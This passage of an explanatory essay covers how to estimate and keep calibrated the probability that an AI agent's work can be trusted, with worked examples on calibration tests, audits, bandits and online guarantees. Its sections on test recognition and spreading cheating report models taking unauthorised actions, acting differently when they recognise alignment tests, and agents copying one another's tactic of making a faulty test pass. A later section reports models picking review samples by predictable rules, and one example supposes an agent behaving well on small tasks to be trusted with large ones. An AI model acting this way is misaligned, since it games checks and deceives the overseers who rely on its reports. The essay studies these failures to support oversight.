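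A manager who uses the forecast of 0.9 to predict where failures will occur expects eight among the 80 fixes and two among the 20 migrations, but six of the ten failures are actually migrations. In Vashistha and Farahi's own example, one model of American home ownership beat another on accuracy, Brier score and ECE, but its estimate of homeowners' average age was biased and the other model's was not.

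They call a model I-trustworthy if it is locally calibrated:

Pr(Y = 1 | x, p) = p

for every value of the features x and every stated probability p. The features are those that matter for the inference, and the model need not have used them. To test this, they take the error Y − p of every case and average the following product over all pairs of different cases i and j:

(Yᵢ − pᵢ)(Yⱼ − pⱼ) × k(pᵢ, pⱼ) × l(xᵢ, xⱼ).

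The kernels k and l are large when two cases have similar probabilities or similar features, and small otherwise. If the model is locally calibrated, the errors of different cases are unrelated and the products average to zero. If it is overconfident about one kind of task, similar cases tend to have errors of the same sign, so the average is positive.

In the coding example, the average error is −0.2 for migrations and +0.05 for fixes. If l is 1 for two tasks of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the average product is 0.2² × 0.04 + 0.8² × 0.0025 = 0.0032. Setting l to 1 for every pair tests only ordinary calibration, and the average product is then zero because pairs of a migration and a fix contribute −0.0032. Simulations of a locally calibrated model show how large the average product could be by chance. The weighted average error of the cases near any point also shows whether the model's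 estimates are too high or too low there.

Vashistha and Farahi applied the test to a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Four standard recalibration methods all reduced the error, but the test still found miscalibration by age, gender and race. It also found miscalibration by income and race in home-ownership models that had already been multicalibrated. Multicalibration can miss this because it covers only its chosen groups, while local calibration must hold at every value of the features.

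The test becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows, and its results depend on the choice of kernels. Its p-value reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the error. In a home-ownership data set with 48,660 cases, the test detected an error with a squared size of 0.0001 (p = 0.002). In a heart-disease data set with 918 cases, it measured errors about 30 times as large but could not distinguish them from chance (p between 0.22 and 0.26). A user therefore needs to know the size of the error and its consequences before deciding whether it matters.

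### Evidence from weakest to strongest

Someone who offers trust probabilities can support them with evidence of increasing strength:

1. On past cases, successes had higher estimates than failures.
2. On new tasks of the same kind, the estimates were calibrated and had a better proper score than the base rate.
3. They also beat a baseline that used only information available at the time, with intervals based on whole attempts.
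4. They were calibrated separately at each step, and for each kind of task and level of stakes where an error would change a decision.
5. They stayed calibrated on later tasks and on agents that played no part in the fitting.
6. People or agents who used them made better decisions than they would have made without them.

Many published estimators satisfy the first item, and a few come close to satisfying the second. RLCR did modestly better than the base rate on familiar HotpotQA questions, while Zhang and colleagues' HTC method probably only matched it on the hardest benchmark.

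The third item is harder. In Lin and colleagues' tests, some estimates ranked attempts better than the step count did, but none had a clearly better Brier score. No study described so far has shown the fourth for an agent, and the late steps on HotpotQA clearly fail it. Evidence on the fifth is mixed. Cao found no widespread failure on new agents but did find two persistent errors, and HTC's calibration carried over to some benchmarks but failed badly on others.

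There is some evidence for the sixth item, but only from benchmarks. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trained agents to pass a calibrated confidence along with their answers. Across three ways of organising the agents, this improved accuracy over the same kind of system without the confidences, and the confidences measurably changed the receiving agents' decisions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, however, found that acting on predicted failures made agents that usually succeeded perform worse, sometimes drastically. Agents that usually failed gained only about one to three percentage points, even with an ideal critic.

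A direct test would randomly show users either the trust probabilities or only the base rate for each real task, then compare the total losses from checks and errors. With a loss of 5 per check and 15 per error, users would lose an average of 450 per 100 tasks with Forecaster A's constant 0.7, and 290 with Forecaster B's probabilities. None of the studies described here ran such a trial with people supervising agents at work.

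## Keeping estimates accurate after deployment

A calibration test covers particular tasks and tools and one version of the agent. All of these change once people use the agent for real work, and a change in the mix of tasks alone can make the estimates inaccurate. The forecaster in the earlier example gave every coding task 0.9, the average success rate across 80 routine fixes (95 percent succeeded) and 20 database migrations (70 percent). In a new project with equal numbers of each, the same agent will succeed 82.5 percent of the time, but the forecaster will still give every task 0.9.

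Calibrating the forecasts separately for fixes and migrations would avoid this problem, but the forecasts could still become inaccurate if the agent changed. Pan and colleagues treat reliability evidence as expired when the model, its tools or the documents it searches change, and they call for retesting whatever the change affects. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single component seems to have failed. Some agents also modify themselves as they work. Pan and colleagues would treat such an agent as a new version after every change it keeps, and would require it to qualify again.

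Forgetting factors let an estimate follow changes like these, but only as fast as outcomes arrive. If forecasts of 0.9 are accurate, 100 tasks should produce between 84 and 96 successes. If the agent's success rate has dropped to 82.5 percent, the count will fall below that range only about six times in ten. A similar check with 200 tasks would detect the drop nearly nine times in ten. The outcome labels can also become less reliable, since verifiers can make more errors as agents change.

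### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why a model took unauthorised actions during a security evaluation. For the detailed report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's newer models broke the rules less often than the model in the incident, but they also recognised the scenarios as alignment tests more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. In separate tests, AISI found that every model could reliably tell its test scenarios from deployment data when asked.

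Suppose an agent follows the rules in 99.5 percent of the cases that it recognises as tests and in 95 percent of all others. If it recognises 80 percent of the test cases, it will follow the rules in 98.6 percent of tests but only 95 percent of cases in deployment. If a check costs $5 and a broken rule costs $200, the threshold for accepting work unchecked is 97.5 percent. A user who relies on the test result would accept the work unchecked and lose an average of $10 per task, twice the price of a check.

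Test results can also be too pessimistic, because a model that identifies its surroundings as a simulation may do things it wouldn't do to real people. Comparing runs in which the model recognised the test with runs in which it didn't helps a little, but testers learn about recognition mainly from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and both can be incomplete.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

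Most tests measure one agent at a time, but many deployed agents read and build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested what difference this makes. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

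When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

A forecaster who had tested the agents alone would estimate a 0.93 chance that an agent follows the rule, which is far too high for a team whose record contains an accepted cheat. The error grows with the number of agents. Suppose four such agents work in turn and each sees what the earlier ones submitted. All four would cheat in about one team in 42,000 if each cheated independently 7 percent of the time, but in about one team in 17 if agents cheat 94 percent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat.

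The effect varied a lot between models. This table gives the percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

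The instructions probably explain why the first column is high for gpt-5.6-luna. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when it was left out. A small change in wording can therefore invalidate a trust probability, just as a new model can.

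Cheats spread even after they were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Of the agents who were warned, 20 percent cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when it labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the record would help.

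Vaid ran networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an outbreak would begin in ordinary work.

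Evidence from real deployments is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated anyway. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided what each agent saw.

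A user who plans to deploy agents in a team should therefore test them in that team, and treat the contents of the shared record as part of the test conditions. Pan and colleagues cite two further reasons for testing the whole team: agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and in some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation lead to more unauthorised actions even as the agents complete more tasks.

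### Work that nobody checks

The best evidence about deployment comes from the outcomes of real work, but a user who trusts an agent stops collecting them. Suppose a check costs $5 and an error costs $50, so a check is worth its cost only when the probability of success is below 0.9. Of the agent's 1,000 tasks a month, the forecaster gives 800 a probability of 0.95, and the user accepts these unchecked. The other 200 get 0.6, and the user checks them all.

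An update then lowers the agent's success rate on the 800 trusted tasks to 80 percent. The user now loses an average of $10 on each of these tasks, when a check would cost $5, so the extra loss is $4,000 a month. The checks don't reveal the drop, because the user checks only the other 200 tasks. Complaints may reveal some of the errors, but only those that somebody notices.

The remedy is to audit a small random sample of trusted tasks. Auditing 5 percent of them means 40 audits a month. While the agent is working well, each audit costs $5 and saves an average of $2.50 by catching errors, for a net cost of $100 a month. The audits should find about two errors a month before the update and about eight after it. A user who investigates whenever they find six or more in a month will have a false alarm in about 1 month in 70, and will notice the drop in accuracy within the first month 84 percent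 of the time.

Auditing 1 percent instead would save $80 a month, but the user would need five months to collect 40 audits. If the agent deteriorated in the meantime, four more months of undetected errors would cost $16,000.

The user also has to weight the audits correctly. In the month after the update, the user has 240 outcomes: 120 successes on the 200 tasks that always get a check, and 32 successes in the 40 audits. Pooling them gives a success rate of 152/240, or 63 percent. But each audited task stands for 20 trusted ones, so the right estimate is

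(120 + 20 × 32) / 1,000 = 0.76,

which is the agent's true success rate over all tasks. More auditing doesn't necessarily fix an unweighted estimate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores determine which cases get an audit, an estimate that ignores this can settle on the wrong value however many audits there are.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyses the same problem for companies that release a software change without a live experiment if it scores well enough in offline tests. Such a rule may be meant to keep the share of harmful releases small, but companies can't tell whether it does from the releases that skipped the experiment. To find out, they can run the experiment on a random share of the changes that qualify to skip it. The problem can be worse when people choose what to check by unrecorded hunches instead of a recorded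 score, because the data may then not be enough even to estimate how scores relate to outcomes.

An ordinary random-number generator, not a language model, should choose which tasks to review. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) asked models to send about 1 percent of customer requests to human review at random. When the requests had no identifiers, four models selected none of 384, where about four would be expected. With identifiers, the models made 78 selections in 2,304 answers, all of which matched a simple rule, such as a request number divisible by 100. Anyone who knew the rule and could choose the identifiers could avoid review. A random-number generator doesn't have this weakness. If it picks tasks only after the agent has finished them, the agent also gets no sign of which tasks will count as a test.

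### Learning when to rely on an AI

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that can automate the decision whether to rely on an AI. It picks one of several options based on the circumstances of a case, then uses the resulting reward to improve its next choice. Because it normally learns only how well the option it picked turned out, it must sometimes try options that look inferior. One common version, LinUCB, predicts each option's reward from a weighted sum of the circumstances, adds a bonus that is larger when there is little relevant data, and picks the option with the highest total. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the predicted reward is a rough estimate of the chance of being right. The bonus deliberately raises the total above that estimate, which makes the total an optimistic upper bound rather than a cautious lower one.

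Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, applied three bandits to recorded decisions that people had made with AI advice. Each bandit receives the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, estimates the best answer, and marks each opinion that agrees with that estimate as one to trust. They measure miscalibrated trust as the reward lost compared with perfect decisions.

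The table gives total rewards for one group of decisions from each of three earlier studies. In these studies, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, whether defendants would violate the terms of their release, and whether a lesion in a colonoscopy was of a certain type.

| Decisions | Maximum | AI alone | Person with AI | LinUCB | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
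| Speed dating | 2,400 | 1,680 | 1,537 | 2,263 | 960 | 1,880 |
| Defendants | 1,100,000 | 663,560 | 635,340 | 726,313 | 744,700 | 546,800 |
| Colonoscopy | 8,619 | 6,303 | 5,979 | 6,887 | 4,380 | 7,858 |

Henrique and Santos report gains of 10 to 38 percent, which roughly matches the best bandit's improvement over the AI alone. But a different bandit was best on each dataset, and someone starting on a new problem wouldn't know which to use. On each of the three datasets, at least one bandit did worse than the people it was meant to help.

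The result for defendants probably doesn't reflect learning about when to trust the AI. The decision tree's total was the same in all 100 runs, although each run presented the cases in a different order. The reward for each case was 100 minus the absolute difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which was either 0 or 100. If 7,447 of the 11,000 defendants complied, stating zero risk for everyone would earn exactly 744,700. As shown earlier, the absolute difference is not a proper score and rewards this kind of exaggeration.

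Repeated cases may explain part of the other gains, so gains on new cases will probably be smaller. The 8,619 colonoscopy diagnoses concern only 504 lesions, so each lesion came up about 17 times, and the bandit may have learned from earlier verdicts on it. In the speed-dating data, the AI was right exactly 70 percent of the time in all three groups of participants, which suggests that everyone judged the same small set of people.

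This test also replayed old decisions, so nobody saw the bandit's advice. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that their method needs an immediate and accurate reward after every decision. In practice, a user who accepts an agent's work without checking it often doesn't find out whether it was correct, so a bandit would need random audits too.

### A testbed with hand-set scores

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tries to correct users' trust during a conversation. It keeps one score for how trustworthy the system is and another for how much the user trusts it. If the scores differ by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the chatbot displays a warning and may change its instructions to the language model. Fifteen people used it for legal, financial or hiring tasks over 144 recorded steps, while a hidden observer introduced flaws and corrections.

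The system's score starts at 0.925, the language model's result on the MMLU knowledge test. After that, it changes only when the observer enters a good or bad event and rates its severity. Fixed weights convert each entry into a number, which is 0.725 for a good event of the highest severity and 0.275 for an equally severe bad one. A formula then combines this number with earlier evidence. Ding and colleagues chose the weights by hand to produce plausible behaviour and did not check them against data.

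Nobody can test whether the score is calibrated, because it doesn't refer to any event with an outcome. Its starting value made users appear to trust the system too little at the start of every session. One participant's trust in the legal scenario was 0.658 before the conversation began, 0.267 below the system's score. But MMLU results are weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles a particular legal task. Measuring a success rate near 0.9 to within 0.06 takes about 96 labelled tasks, and no session had close to that many.

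Ding and colleagues list three ways in which the system missed its own requirements. The first is the benchmark start. The second is that the system did not respond according to risk, even though they gave riskier scenarios lower thresholds. The third is that the design prescribed explanations when users trusted the system too much, but the extra explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases, largely because the scoring rule raises the system's score when it makes a correction.

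Users' trust scores did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws that the observer introduced. When users trusted the system too much and received only the standard warning, their score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. With 15 participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an accurate estimate may not change behaviour if it reaches users only as a generic warning.

### What online methods guarantee

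Many methods for estimating uncertainty assume that cases are independent draws from an unchanging source. Lin and colleagues note that this assumption does not generally hold for agents that act in an environment. Some online methods, which update after every outcome, drop the assumption and still offer a guarantee.

The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published the best-known result in 1998. They imagined an opponent who chooses the outcomes to make the forecasts wrong. An opponent who can predict each forecast can prevent calibration by making the task fail whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more and succeed whenever it is lower, so every forecast is wrong by at least one half. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even if the opponent knows the method, as long as the opponent doesn't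 know the random draws.

A simple version of the method shows why randomness helps. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast for each. Suppose the total is +4 at 0.6, where forecasts have been too low, and −2 at 0.7, where they have been too high. The forecaster then states 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3. The expected product of the total and the next error is

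1/3 × 4 × (Y − 0.6) − 2/3 × 2 × (Y − 0.7) = 4/3 × 0.1 = 0.13.

The outcome Y cancels, so the opponent's choice makes no difference. This product determines how fast the totals can grow, so the opponent can't drive them up quickly. The forecaster can make the remaining error as small as they like by using more closely spaced values.

The guarantee requires no knowledge of the tasks, so it can't ensure that the forecasts are useful. It also holds only in the long run, which can take a very large number of forecasts to reach. In the classic methods, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes about eight times as many. The forecaster must also see every outcome, so even trusted work has to be checked.

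Adaptive conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for ranges. Suppose a user wants a range for the cost of each task that misses the true cost 10 percent of the time. In the method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the user keeps a working miss rate α, where a smaller α means a wider range, and updates it after each task:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the cost fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. Because α can't drift far outside the interval from 0 to 1, the misses must average out. If α starts at 0.1, the share of misses after 1,000 tasks will be within 1.9 percentage points of 10 percent, whatever the tasks were. After 100 tasks, the guarantee is only 19 points, which is useless.

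This guarantee doesn't require informative ranges either. A forecaster who gives the range "any cost at all" nine times out of ten and an impossible range the tenth time will miss exactly 10 percent of the time. The guarantee would also hold if all the misses fell on the most expensive tasks.

### When one task outweighs the rest

Suppose an agent succeeds on 999 tasks worth $10 each and fails on one worth $100,000. A forecaster who said 0.999 every time is perfectly calibrated on this record, with a Brier score of about 0.001. But the forecasts imply an expected loss of

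0.001 × (999 × $10 + $100,000) = $110,

while the actual loss was $100,000.

Part of the remedy is to apply the cost threshold to each task separately. If a check costs $5, a 0.001 chance of losing $100,000 justifies it, so the user would have checked the large task, whereas a user with a single cut-off of 0.99 for all tasks would not have. But high-stakes work is often expensive to check. If a proper review costs $500, the threshold is 0.995, and the forecast of 0.999 is above it, so the user would skip the review.

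The forecaster can also measure calibration in dollars by weighting each task's error by its stakes. In the example, the signed gap is then +0.91 instead of zero, but it depends almost entirely on one task. The effective sample size is 1.2 tasks instead of 1,000, using a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. That one failure could be bad luck, and the same forecaster would have looked excellent if the task had succeeded.

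It is better to let the estimate itself depend on the stakes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99 percent of $10 tasks, 98 percent of $100 tasks and 96 percent of $1,000 tasks. Each tenfold increase roughly halves the odds of success, from 99 to 49 to 24. If that continues, the odds at $100,000 will be about 6, which gives a success probability of 0.86 and an expected loss of $14,000. If success instead levels off at 96 percent, the expected loss will be $4,000. The user can't tell from the smaller tasks which is right, but a $500 review is worthwhile either way. Auditing more of the largest available tasks would narrow the range most. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* makes a similar point, that outcomes far from the usual range are the most informative about the slope of such a relationship.

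Even a slight suspicion can change the decision. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent succeeds on only half of large tasks, perhaps because they are unlike the tasks in its record or because it has behaved well on small tasks to be trusted with large ones. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that it succeeds on 99.9 percent of them. The trust probability for the first large task is then 0.994, and the expected loss is about $600, which is more than the review costs. If the agent failed that task, the probability that it is unreliable on large tasks would rise from 1 to 83 percent.

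The 1 percent is a judgement, and users will rarely have enough experience to replace it with a measured rate. Skipping the review would be justified if the failure rate on large tasks were below 0.5 percent, but showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 600 such tasks without a failure. At ten a year, that would take 60 years, and developers replace their models every few months. Tests with simulated stakes would provide more data, but an agent that detects the simulation may behave differently when the money is real. For now, users have little choice but to review every large task or limit how much they can lose on any single one.
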